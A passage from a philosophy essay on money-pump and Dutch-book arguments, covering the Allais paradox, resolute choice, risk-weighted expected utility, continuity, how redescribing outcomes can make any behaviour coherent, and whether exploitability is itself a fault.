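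The theory of incomplete preferences has mostly kept transitivity. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), models with several utility functions give up completeness and keep transitivity, while models of regret do the reverse. Its experimental data on choice under uncertainty violate both axioms together. Earlier work had shown that preferences could in principle be both incomplete and cyclic, but nobody had built such a model on the form of independence that the standard theories of risk share, or tested one against data.

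## Must an agent weigh risks as expected utility does?

Iris's preferences satisfied independence, even though she couldn't rank the egg against the album. Many people who can rank every gamble they are offered violate independence. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example. Suppose Clara would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million, because she doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. But she would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million, because she could easily get nothing either way and $5 million is a much bigger prize.

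When asked about either choice, most people answer as Clara does. The economist Maurice Allais published the original version in 1953. In it, people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million, but they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

### No utility function fits

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be Clara's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she maximises expected utility, her preference for the certain million requires

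u(1) > 0.9u(5) + 0.1u(0)

and her preference for the 45% chance requires

0.45u(5) + 0.55u(0) > 0.5u(1) + 0.5u(0).

Doubling both sides of the second inequality and subtracting u(0) from each gives

0.9u(5) + 0.1u(0) > u(1),

which contradicts the first. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much she values money, or on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. An expected utility maximiser may well prefer the certain million to the 90% chance, if another $4 million would improve her life by less than a ninth as much as the first million did. But she must then also prefer the 50% chance of $1 million.

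The conflict with independence is easiest to see with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Clara gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets either $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, these options are a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Adding the same chance of nothing to both options has reversed her preference, which independence forbids.

### Paying before the toss and after it

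Yudkowsky uses the coin to take money from someone like Clara. A switch, currently set to A, determines what she gets on tails, which is $1 million at A or a 90% chance of $5 million at B. Before the toss, she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. She now prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A. She has paid two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed heads, she would have lost one cent, because the switch only matters on tails.

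This works only if Clara doesn't expect the second offer. If she knows that she will move the switch back after tails, she also knows that her first penny buys nothing, so she leaves the switch alone. The job candidate escaped the standard pump for cyclic preferences in the same way.

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that works on someone who looks ahead. Clara now starts with a ticket that pays nothing on heads and gives her a 90% chance of $5 million on tails. A dealer tells her about two offers. Before the toss, he will offer to leave her alone for $10. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket. She reasons backwards:

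1. After tails, she would sell the ticket, because she prefers $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million.
2. Refusing to pay now therefore gives her a 50% chance of $1 million.
3. Paying gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, less $10. She prefers this, so she pays.

In effect, she pays the dealer not to offer her a million dollars. She could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers, and whatever happens she has $10 less than if she had. As in the Upfront Money Pump, she never has to trust her own judgement after a mistake. The pump also uses only strict preferences, so it works on agents with preferential gaps.

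The full independence axiom also forbids a milder pattern, in which someone prefers $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million but is indifferent between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Gustafsson turns this into Clara's pattern by taking a dollar off the million. The person would still prefer $999,999 to the 90% chance of $5 million. But a 50% chance of $999,999 is worse than a 50% chance of $1 million, so by transitivity it is also worse than the 45% chance of $5 million. Only completeness rules out the possibility that the person can't compare the 50% and 45% chances at all. Anyone who doubts transitivity or completeness can therefore accept that Clara is exploitable without accepting independence in full.

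Allais's own version needs a different pump, because someone can have his pair of preferences without violating the strict form of independence. Gustafsson adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a fair coin decides which of Allais's two choices the agent will face. She starts with the option she likes less in each case, and after the toss she would pay $2 to swap it for the other. Before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million, whether or not she will swap. Swapping would only cost her $2, so beforehand she would pay $1 to prevent it. She could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

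### A qualified result

Economists had claimed for years that people who violate independence could be led to "make book" against themselves. According to Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, this defence of expected utility was widely quoted, but apparently nobody had written it down, and it was wrong as it stood. Green worked out what can be proved, using a model in which an outsider knows a person's preferences, can arrange for a risk to unfold in stages, and can offer replacements along the way. The person accepts any replacement that is at least as good as what they hold at that stage.

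If her preferences violate independence, the outsider can lead her from some uncertain starting position to a result that is never better than what she started with and sometimes worse. To do this, he must be able to see how her original risk turns out and adjust his offers to match. Clara's dealer can do this because he watches the coin.

Much less follows if she starts with a fixed sum of money, because the outsider can then exploit her only if she prefers some mixture of two lotteries to each of them. Suppose she values a coin toss between two raffle tickets at $100, but either ticket alone at only $90. She will pay $100 for the toss and then sell whichever ticket she gets for $90, losing $10. Preferences that never favour a mixture over both its parts are called quasi-convex, and many preferences that violate independence are quasi-convex.

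Green therefore concludes that he has a strong argument for quasi-convexity but "only a qualified bolstering of the argument for linearity", which is what independence adds. His result is also limited because the people in his model never consider what offers will come next. Gustafsson's pump removes that limitation, but it still requires Clara to start with a risky ticket and the dealer to see the coin.

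### Keeping the ticket

Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if she always carries out the plan she judged best at the start and, at each point, considers only what can still happen. The second condition is called decision-tree separability. Clara violates independence, so she can't meet both conditions. When she pays the dealer $10, she considers only what can still happen but abandons the best plan, which was to keep the ticket for free. She can avoid the payment by carrying out that plan, but then she must reject decision-tree separability.

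The philosopher Edward McClennen defended one way of doing this, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Before the toss, Clara compares whole plans. The best plan is to refuse both offers, which gives her a 45% chance of $5 million at no charge. She adopts this plan and sticks to it, so if the coin lands tails and the dealer offers her a million dollars, she turns it down, although she would have taken it if offered the same choice without a coin toss.

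Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, arrives at the same behaviour for a different reason. He argues that a risk someone has already borne is used up but still relevant to what she should want now. After tails, Clara has come through a 50% risk of getting nothing, and she still values the ticket as part of the whole gamble. Since she preferred the 45% chance of $5 million before the toss, she prefers to keep the ticket after it. She isn't tempted by the million, so she doesn't need a resolution to refuse it.

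Machina's best-known example is of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. After the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, and it would be odd to tell the mother that she may as well toss again because she is indifferent between the children. The chance Benjamin had seems to matter even though he has lost it.

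Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat that Abigail wins in a fair toss is a different outcome from one that her mother hands her. Fairness is then part of the outcome, and the mother doesn't need to consider branches she can no longer reach. This is a good reply for the mother, but it makes the example less useful to Clara, who would have to say that a million dollars after a coin toss is a different outcome from a million dollars without one. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that debates about inconsistency over time have mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, but that similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness.

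### What is Clara thinking when she refuses?

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only while its defenders leave the details vague. Suppose the coin has landed tails and Clara turns down the million. If she still prefers the million, refusing it is irrational, because her preferences are supposed to take in everything she cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier and others have answered that the plan has served her well, because it gives her something better than she could have expected without it. Gustafsson agrees that this was a good reason to adopt the plan. But after tails, the alternative to following it is a million dollars, which she prefers to the ticket, rather than whatever she would have had without a plan.

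If adopting the plan changed Clara's preferences so that she now wants the ticket more, her money is protected, but only because she gave up the preferences that the argument criticises. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." Being able to change her preferences at will would also be an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and a problem that did include it could penalise her for using it. A similar reply applies to the suggestion that Clara can no longer take the million once she has made her plan. Odysseus couldn't steer towards the Sirens because his crew had tied him to the mast, but Clara has only made a decision, and nothing prevents her from taking the money.

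Or she may care about sticking to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson finds this irrational, because having decided to do something doesn't by itself give her a reason to do it, and her reasons for deciding no longer apply.

These objections are effective against the view that Clara acts against her preferences when the dealer offers her a cheque. They are less effective against Machina's account, on which she neither acts against her preferences nor changes them. When she said she preferred $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, she was talking about a choice with no coin toss before it. Gustafsson would reply that heads can no longer happen, so it is as irrelevant as a sunk cost. But Clara's original preferences already depended on what she would get on heads. If that was unreasonable, one could criticise it directly, without a dealer. If it was reasonable, she can ask why it stops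 being reasonable when the coin lands.

The argument is not circular. Before the toss, Clara may have to live with heads, but once the coin has landed tails, she won't. Someone could therefore think that heads matters before the toss and not after it, and the pump shows that this person will pay for what she could have kept. Still, the argument has little force against someone who rejects decision-tree separability for the same reason that she rejects independence.

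Machina faces a greater difficulty in saying which past risks count. Suppose Clara's sister has the same preferences, and has found a ticket in a drawer that gives her a 90% chance of $5 million. Both women can exchange their tickets for $1 million. On his view, the sister should accept and Clara should refuse, although they have the same prospects. Clara has also faced earlier risks, such as the drive to the dealer's office and her childhood illnesses. If all these risks count, she can't tell what she prefers until she has reviewed her whole life. If only the coin toss counts, she needs a reason for starting there. McClennen can say that she should start from the moment she adopted her plan, but then whether she should take the $1 million may depend on whether she made up her mind before or after the toss.

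### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which Clara's preferences are rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she adds an attitude to risk to the agent's credences and utilities. A function r gives the weight that the agent attaches to a probability of doing at least so well, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. To evaluate a gamble, list its outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, then add each improvement, multiplied by the weight of the probability of getting at least that much:

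REU(L) = u(o₁) + r(P₂)(u(o₂) − u(o₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁))

Here P₂ is the probability of getting o₂ or better, and so on. If r(p) = p for every probability p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. An agent who dislikes risk gives the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability.

Suppose Clara's utilities are 0 for nothing, 10 for $1 million and 12 for $5 million. She weights a 45% chance at 0.35, a 50% chance at 0.4 and a 90% chance at 0.8.

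| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 10 | 10 |
| 90% chance of $5 million | 10.8 | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 |
| 50% chance of $1 million | 5 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| 45% chance of $5 million | 5.4 | 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 |

The $5 million option has the higher expected utility both times. The risk-weighted figures match Clara's preferences, because the step from a 90% chance to certainty matters much more to her than the step from 45% to 50%.

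Buchak's theory keeps completeness and transitivity. It also keeps a dominance principle, which Gustafsson notes she accepts. Under this principle, an agent prefers one gamble to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some level. So Clara never picks a plainly worse gamble in a single choice. But the theory drops the assumption that each possible result contributes to a gamble's value separately from the others. The value that a prize on tails adds can depend on what Clara would get on heads. Independence holds only among gambles that share the same ordering of the possible states from worst to best.

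Following the theory doesn't protect Clara from the dealer. If she expects to sell her ticket after tails, refusing to pay him is worth 4 to her and the ticket is worth 4.2, so she will pay any fee that lowers the ticket's value by less than 0.2. To avoid paying, she needs McClennen's resolute choice or Machina's view of past risks. Gustafsson cites Buchak's book for the form of resolute choice in which the agent acts against her preferences.

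Clara is safer if she starts with a fixed sum than if she already holds a risk. As a probability rises, each additional percentage point adds at least as much weight as the one before. If her weights follow this pattern throughout, she never prefers a mixture to both its parts, so by Green's theorem no outsider can lead her from a fixed sum to a result that is never better and sometimes worse.

### A risk that no small gain is worth

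Under expected utility theory, Clara can dislike risk as much as she wants, by giving extra money very little utility, but continuity rules out treating any outcome as too bad to risk at all. Suppose Hugh prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any probability of death, however small, for the second bar. He violates continuity, which requires that some small enough risk be worth taking.

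Gustafsson tries to show how such a person can be exploited. Hugh is about to receive two candy bars, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that he will die instead. A dealer offers to remove the risk for one of the bars, and Hugh accepts. He would also give up a bar if the risk were one in a billion or one in a trillion. As the risk shrinks, the prospect without it becomes almost identical to the one he already had, but he still gives the dealer a bar for a change that will almost certainly make no difference.

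This is only close to a money pump, because Hugh's payment saves his life in the unlikely case where he would have died. He doesn't face a sure loss, and his choice isn't dominated. Gustafsson therefore needs a new premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for something arbitrarily similar to what one could have kept for free. He admits that this premise may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps. His argument also assumes the other three axioms, which rule out the remaining ways of violating continuity.

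No series of offers can force a sure loss on every agent who violates continuity. For example, an agent might prefer whichever of two lotteries has the lower probability of the worst outcome, compare the probabilities of the next worst outcome only if those are equal, and so on. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity. Gustafsson cites a 2020 proof by Kacper Kowalczyk that nobody can money-pump such an agent into a sure loss.

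Continuity also rules out the opposite attitude, a willingness to pay a fixed amount for any chance, however tiny, of some wonderful prize. Someone who values the prize infinitely more than money should presumably pay any finite amount for that chance, which Gustafsson calls fanatical. But he allows that an infinite difference in value may justify paying so much, so his argument is compelling only if rational agents have no such infinite preferences. Hugh can make the same defence, since he has made a good trade if death is infinitely worse for him than losing a candy bar.

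Hugh's preferences would still give him a strange life. Almost any two acts open to him differ slightly in their risk of death, and whenever they do, he must choose the safer one. His liking for candy could affect his choice only between acts with exactly the same risk, so he would hardly ever act on it. But he would not be defeating himself by his own standards, since he cares more about avoiding even the smallest chance of death than about any amount of candy.

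## Can redescribing outcomes make any behaviour coherent?

Clara would not have violated independence if winning a million dollars after a coin toss were a different outcome from winning a million dollars without one. The axiom constrains her only when the same prizes appear in both choices. Similarly, an agent in a money pump has paid for something it could have kept for free only if it ends up with what it started with, less the payment. So neither standard applies until someone has decided which outcomes are the same.

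*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a man who pays to travel to Paris and later pays to travel home. He ends up where he started with less money, like the diner who paid a penny to end up with her original mushroom slice. But the airline hasn't exploited him, because he wanted a few days in Paris. Being at home after a trip to Paris is a different outcome from having been at home all week.

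The diner could similarly say that she wanted a mushroom slice she had first traded away and then got back. This is hard to believe, but the four axioms allow it because they don't limit what an outcome may include.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah shows how far this can go. Suppose we know an agent's policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of the world. We can then define a utility function on histories and actions:

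U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum over all its actions. Each action that follows its policy gets 1, the maximum, and any other action gets 0. So the agent maximises this function, whatever its policy is. Grace imagines a creature that just twitches on the ground. Under this construction, each twitch is the best action in its situation. She adds that the creature's behaviour would also fit a desire for the exact history of the universe that is taking place, or indifference between all outcomes.

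The pizza example shows why this works. Two of the eight possible sets of strict preferences were cycles. If we describe each slice partly by what the diner turned down to get it, "mushroom instead of pineapple" and "mushroom instead of onion" become separate outcomes. The three toppings then become six outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. No chain of preferences can lead from one pair to another, so no cycle can form and all eight sets are consistent.

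Shah assumes a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about lotteries, so he takes them to require only transitive preferences in such a world. An observer can always attribute transitive preferences to the agent by ranking the history it chose above the others. But the construction also works when results depend on chance. An agent that bets on a coin gets a utility of 1 for placing the bet, however the coin lands.

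The representation theorem still has content, because its axioms rule out many patterns of preference over any fixed list of outcomes. No utility function on plain toppings fits the diner's cycle, and none on sums of money fits Clara's two choices. The one-line function fits both by using a much longer list of outcomes, but it predicts nothing, because we would have to know what the agent would choose before we could write down its utilities. With a fixed list, transitivity lets us predict a third preference from two others.

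### Escaping the dean and the dealer

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers how the job candidate could redescribe his outcomes in the same way. In the Upfront Money Pump, he paid $20 to keep his full professorship because he preferred it, even at that price, to the associate professorship he would otherwise have taken. Suppose he now distinguishes two versions of the full professorship less $20. He prefers the ordinary version to the associate professorship, but he prefers the associate professorship to the full one less $20 *when he could have kept it for free*. The dean can offer him only that second version, so he refuses to pay and takes the associate professorship at the next offer, with all three of his original preferences intact.

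Clara can do something similar by appealing to regret. Suppose that losing a gamble would upset her much more if she had turned down a certain million to take it. As before, winning nothing has a utility of 0 for her, $1 million has 10 and $5 million has 12, but winning nothing after refusing a certain million has −10. The 90% chance of $5 million is then worth (0.9 × 12) − (0.1 × 10) = 9.8, so she prefers the certain million. When she compares a 45% chance of $5 million with a 50% chance of $1 million, there is no certain prize to turn down. The two gambles are still worth 5.4 and 5, so she prefers the 45% chance. Both preferences now maximise expected utility.

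Regret also changes what she buys when she pays the dealer $10 not to offer her $1 million for her ticket after tails. Ignoring the fee, her three plans have these expected utilities:

| Plan | Without regret | With regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the dealer not to make the offer | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Refuse to pay, and sell the ticket after tails | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse to pay, and keep the ticket after tails | 5.4 | 4.9 |

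If we leave regret out of the outcomes, keeping the ticket for free is as good as paying, so she has wasted her $10. If we include regret, keeping the ticket risks the worst outcome of all, and her $10 removes that risk, which she couldn't have done for free. So the description that makes her preferences satisfy independence also means that the dealer hasn't exploited her.

### Which differences may an agent care about?

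If agents could redescribe outcomes without limit, any sequence of choices would be compatible with rationality. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines how the philosopher John Broome dealt with this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences look cyclic. But Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his ranking is consistent: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering. The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar example about manners. A guest picks a big apple over an orange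 and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, he politely takes the small one and leaves the big one for his host.

Both explanations are sensible. But if we accept every explanation of this sort, transitivity forbids nothing, which Broome calls the emptiness problem. He suggests two remedies. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his requirement of indifference, we may count them as different outcomes, but the agent must be indifferent between them unless some difference makes a preference rational. We can use either remedy against Maurice. If staying at home is a single outcome, he has a cycle. If it is two outcomes and he must be indifferent between them, he can't put them at opposite ends of his ranking.

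Gustafsson uses a principle close to the first remedy, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. It counts two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This seems to differ from Broome's principle only in unusual cases, such as when rationality permits a preferential gap between two outcomes but forbids preferring either. Broome would then count one outcome and Gustafsson two.

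This principle raises a technical worry, because being the same outcome has to be transitive. If the coffee drinker ought to be indifferent between amounts of sugar whose difference she can't taste, one lump would be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one would not be the same as three. Gustafsson again answers that the drinker can tell neighbouring amounts apart indirectly.

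Both philosophers can easily handle the case of the trip to Paris. Nobody thinks rationality requires a man to be indifferent between a week at home and a week in Paris, so he has not paid for something he could have had for free. The diner has a weaker case, since it is hard to see why she should care where her slice has been.

Maurice's case is harder. As Mamou applies Broome's principle, staying at home is a single outcome, so Maurice is irrational. Gustafsson discusses the same three options and is more lenient, because he thinks a person may care about being a coward, but not about the alternative itself. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. That completes a cycle, but nobody can offer him this choice, because offering him mountaineering would change the alternatives. Gustafsson's distinction lets him replace the impossible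 option with staying at home without being a coward. Someone could offer Maurice a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps just after he had come back from the Himalayas, so a money pump is possible.

Gustafsson, by contrast, holds that rationality requires the candidate to be indifferent between the full professorship less $20 and the same thing when he could have kept the professorship for free. This is in tension with the main premise of his money pumps, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Under that premise, what else the candidate could have had matters a great deal, yet he isn't allowed to care about it. Gustafsson can answer that the premise is about choices, and that a foolish purchase doesn't make the thing bought any worse. But a critic can still ask why people may care about cowardice or fairness, which also depend on how an outcome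 came about, but not about having paid a needless fee.

Whether Clara's description is acceptable depends on what her regret consists of. If it is a painful feeling, she may surely care about it as she would about a toothache, and both Broome and Gustafsson should accept her description. If she feels nothing and only minds the fact that she turned down a million, her case is like the candidate's. But the candidate might also have a painful feeling, because he might feel like a fool for paying the dean. If he would rather be an associate professor than a full professor who feels that way, he escapes the charge of incoherence by the same rules. To rule this out, one would have to argue that a rational person wouldn't feel foolish about paying, or wouldn't mind the feeling, and the axioms support neither claim.

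### Leaving it to the agent

Followers of David Hume would object to rules like these. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean accepts any single preference but requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other. Broome argues that this position is unstable because a moderate Humean can't accept either of his remedies, each of which forbids particular preferences. Without them, he argues, transitivity doesn't limit practical preferences, which are preferences between options that someone could really have to choose between.

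Mamou replies that decision theory has always assumed a description of the problem that includes everything relevant to the agent. Savage required a description of the world to leave "no relevant aspect undescribed". Deciding whether a description is the right one then needs a separate theory. The philosopher Philip Pettit had also argued that decision theory depends on an outside account of which outcomes are the same. He thought people want things for their properties, so a man can be drawn to an evening at the cinema because it is entertaining and put off because it would disappoint his mother. Mamou's reply may save the Humean from contradiction, but in making it Mamou concedes that we can't tell from the axioms alone whether Maurice is coherent.

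James Dreier proposed that Maurice's preferences are rational if he cares which alternative he rejects by staying at home, but not if he had never noticed the cycle or doesn't care about the difference. As a test, Dreier uses an imaginary choice between mountaineering and "staying at home instead of going to Rome". If Maurice is consistent, he must prefer the second option, because he ranks it above Rome and Rome above mountaineering.

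Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so she needs to divide the outcome Rome. Her consistent ranking, from best to worst, is Rome instead of mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome instead of home. She fails Dreier's test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, even when she stays at home instead of going to Rome. Yet her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. One could test every such pair, but Mamou thinks this would be an implausible burden on people with many options.

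Grace also thinks that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, together with its behaviour. She imagines an artificial assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant really wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has done badly by its own standards, even though its behaviour would fit some other set of preferences, such as a liking for agreeing to things.

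Someone who equates preferences with dispositions to choose can't draw this distinction. Grace defends it by comparing two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars stay parked for now, but the difference between the couples will probably affect what they do later.

Consulting the agent's real concerns stops the diner from inventing a love of well-travelled pizza. It also clears the man who wanted to see Paris of incoherence, and Clara too if her regret is real. But it gives no grounds for criticising anyone who sincerely cares about strange differences. Grace accepts this, and holds that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent. By the same reasoning, a candidate who truly minds having paid for what he could have kept is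 not incoherent either, and the dean can't exploit him.

### Fixing the outcomes first

John Wentworth called it "wildly misleading" to say that one can rationalise all behaviour as expected utility maximisation. In his view, coherence theorems derive expected utility from a given notion of resources and outcomes. Shah's construction works for every system only because it uses a trivial notion, with whole histories as outcomes. If we first decide what a system's resources are, the theorems yield predictions that could be false. For example, a bacterium swimming in search of food must use limited resources efficiently. If it didn't behave as a theorem predicted, we would learn something about the bacterium or about the pressures under which it evolved.

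Shah agreed with most of this. He accepted that the theorems constrain an agent if we specify its resources and assume that it doesn't care how it uses them but does care about other things they can affect. He was criticising the more abstract argument that an artificial agent's intelligence alone implies it will pursue goals. Wentworth thought this was a fair answer but still worried that many readers had come to think coherence arguments rarely apply to real systems.

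Wentworth also suggested that appeals to whole histories work less well once we know what a system would have done in other circumstances. Shah accepted this, but he may have conceded too much, because his utility function already covers every possible history, including those that never happen. Knowing more about the system's behaviour helps only if we also restrict what its utilities may depend on.

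Wentworth's proposal doesn't require saying what it is rational to want, but someone still has to choose the list of outcomes. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, only the final state has any value. If the final state records only where the traveller is on Sunday night and how much money he has, his trip to Paris was a waste, because he could have stayed home and kept the fare. If it also records where he spent the week, he has done nothing wrong. The theorem doesn't cover Clara's gambles, because its setting involves no uncertainty, but her case also depends on how outcomes are described. She violates independence and wastes $10 if only money counts, but does neither if her feelings count too. An economist who studies traders might sensibly count only money, but would then learn how good they are at making money, not whether they do well by their own standards.

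This makes the formal standard less independent of the informal one than it seemed. To test Clara's preferences against the axioms, we first have to decide whether ending up with nothing is worse for her if she has turned down a million. That decision also determines whether she wasted her $10. If we base it on her real concerns, we have to accept them, however strange they are. If we overrule them, we are judging what she may count as a loss, and we can't then cite her violation of independence as separate evidence that she has defeated herself.

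## Is openness to loss a fault in itself?

The job candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts will probably never meet a dean who exploits them. Even if everyone agreed about which outcomes were the same and what such a dean could do, the candidate might never lose any money. Someone who calls his preferences irrational has to explain why a loss that never happens should count against them.

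On a practical reading, the loss itself is the fault. The candidate's preferences are bad, like a broken lock, because they leave him open to harm. On a diagnostic reading, the fault is a conflict in how he values things, and the loss is only a symptom of it. The conflict would exist even if nobody ever traded with him.

### Losses that never happen

The rarity of exploiters is a problem for the practical reading. Nora's credences in heads and tails add up to 1.3, so a bookie could make a Dutch book against her. But Vineberg points out that Nora may reasonably expect never to meet a clever bookie, and that she can refuse to bet if she does. She may have good reasons to refuse anyway. Large stakes make people anxious, and Ramsey noticed people's "reluctance to bother with trifles" when stakes are small.

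A forum post, *Agency and Coherence*, replies that exploiters might not stay rare, because coherent agents will look for incoherent ones and use them as a resource, whereas nature exploits incoherence only by accident. This may be true, but it makes the fault depend on whom an agent deals with, so Nora would be rational in a village of honest farmers but irrational in a casino, even with the same preferences.

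Another defence starts from cases where nobody can refuse to bet. In 1976, Jackson and Pargetter argued that incoherence is irrational for someone who has to post odds and let an opponent choose the stakes and the side, and they tried to extend this verdict to everyone else. If the opponent is skilled and wants to win, Nora should certainly post coherent odds. But she can post 0.5 and 0.5 while her credences remain 0.6 and 0.7, just as a shopkeeper can quote a price without thinking the goods are worth it.

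Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. Vineberg thinks that for most people, trying to remove every inconsistency would be hopeless and counterproductive. She also denies that someone who avoids inconsistency by having no opinions is more rational than someone who weighs incomplete evidence and makes a mistake. If the only reason to be coherent is to avoid losses, these drawbacks matter a great deal. For example, it would not be worth spending a month rearranging one's beliefs to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20.

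Gustafsson avoids these objections in *Money-Pump Arguments* with the premise that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some situation. He also blames the candidate's preferences rather than the decision to pay, so he comes close to the diagnostic reading, in which the payment mainly reveals what is wrong with the preferences.

### One thing at two prices

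The diagnostic reading goes back to Ramsey. He wrote that if someone violated the laws of probability, his choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd. He mentioned the cunning bettor only after making this point.

In the horse race, for example, a bet on "Amber or Biscuit" pays the same as separate bets on the two horses, but Nora prices it at 60 cents and the separate bets at 50 cents in total. She seems to value one thing at two prices, and the bookie's profit is the difference.

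In 1980 the philosopher Brian Skyrms described the laws of probability as conditions for evaluating bets consistently "no matter how described". In 1993 Brad Armendt called the kind of fault Nora has "divided-mind" inconsistency, which means giving conflicting evaluations of the same option. On this view, refusing to bet doesn't help her, because she still has the two prices.

Vineberg doubts that every violation involves two prices. A mathematician who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem violates the laws of probability, but may have only one price for a bet on it. Even Nora has a defence, because her prices for separate bets on Amber and Biscuit imply a price of 50 cents for the pair only if she values the pair at the sum of the two. If she would pay 60 cents for the pair, she values it the same as the single bet, although her credences still violate additivity. Armendt thinks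 that values generally add up in this way, and that the argument can assume that they do.

The diagnostic reading also gives much more support to the case against cycles than to the case against preferential gaps. Ramsey counted transitivity among the laws of preference, and the candidate's final contract depends on which pairs the dean offers him and in what order. But Iris, who can't rank the egg against the album, hasn't given anything two different values, because she has no exact value for the egg in terms of the album.

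### Beliefs without bets

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen argues that Skyrms and Armendt put the fault in the wrong place. Suppose someone is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow". Her mistake seems to be in her beliefs, whereas having two prices for one bet is a fault in her preferences. These could be the same fault only if having a belief necessarily involved having certain betting preferences, as it does under de Finetti's definition of credences in terms of bets.

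Christensen thinks this definition undermines the argument it is supposed to support. Beliefs are connected to other beliefs as well as to preferences. The laws of probability are worth defending only if the connections among beliefs can fail, so that someone can be confident of rain without being at least as confident of "rain or snow". But if those connections can fail, so can the connection to betting. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives the example of someone confident that his partner loves him, who will bet on it at a high price but will also feel joy and expect them still to be together in five years. Any of these could be missing while the others were present.

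Christensen also imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. Such an agent would still be making a mistake if it thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", and it would be odd to explain that mistake by the bets the agent would make if it came to have preferences.

He therefore proposes a looser link, on which a credence *sanctions* certain bets as fair. A credence of 2/3 justifies regarding a bet of $200 against $100 as fair, other things being equal, even for someone who has good reasons not to gamble. His argument then runs as follows:

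1. A credence sanctions bets at the matching odds as fair.
2. If someone could work out how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, without knowing anything about how the world happens to be, there is something wrong with those odds.
3. If a set of beliefs sanctions each of the odds in a defective set, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

Christensen thinks this argument shows that the laws of probability fit intuitions about fair bets that people can have without knowing any probability theory. He doesn't claim that it is a conclusive proof.

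On this reading, it is less clear that the betting argument for conditionalisation works. In that argument, a bookie profits from Nora's plan to raise her credence that she is ill to 0.6 after a positive test. The bets look fair to her at different times, and a person's beliefs on Monday don't have to agree with her beliefs on Friday. Skyrms and Armendt reply that her credences on Monday already conflict with her commitment to a rule for changing them. Christensen answers with Patrick Maher's example of a superior being who promises a man eternal bliss if he comes to believe that pigs can fly, perhaps by taking drugs. The man can sensibly commit to acquiring the belief, but he wouldn't want to bet on it now. So a person can commit to a future belief without being willing to bet on it now.

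### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

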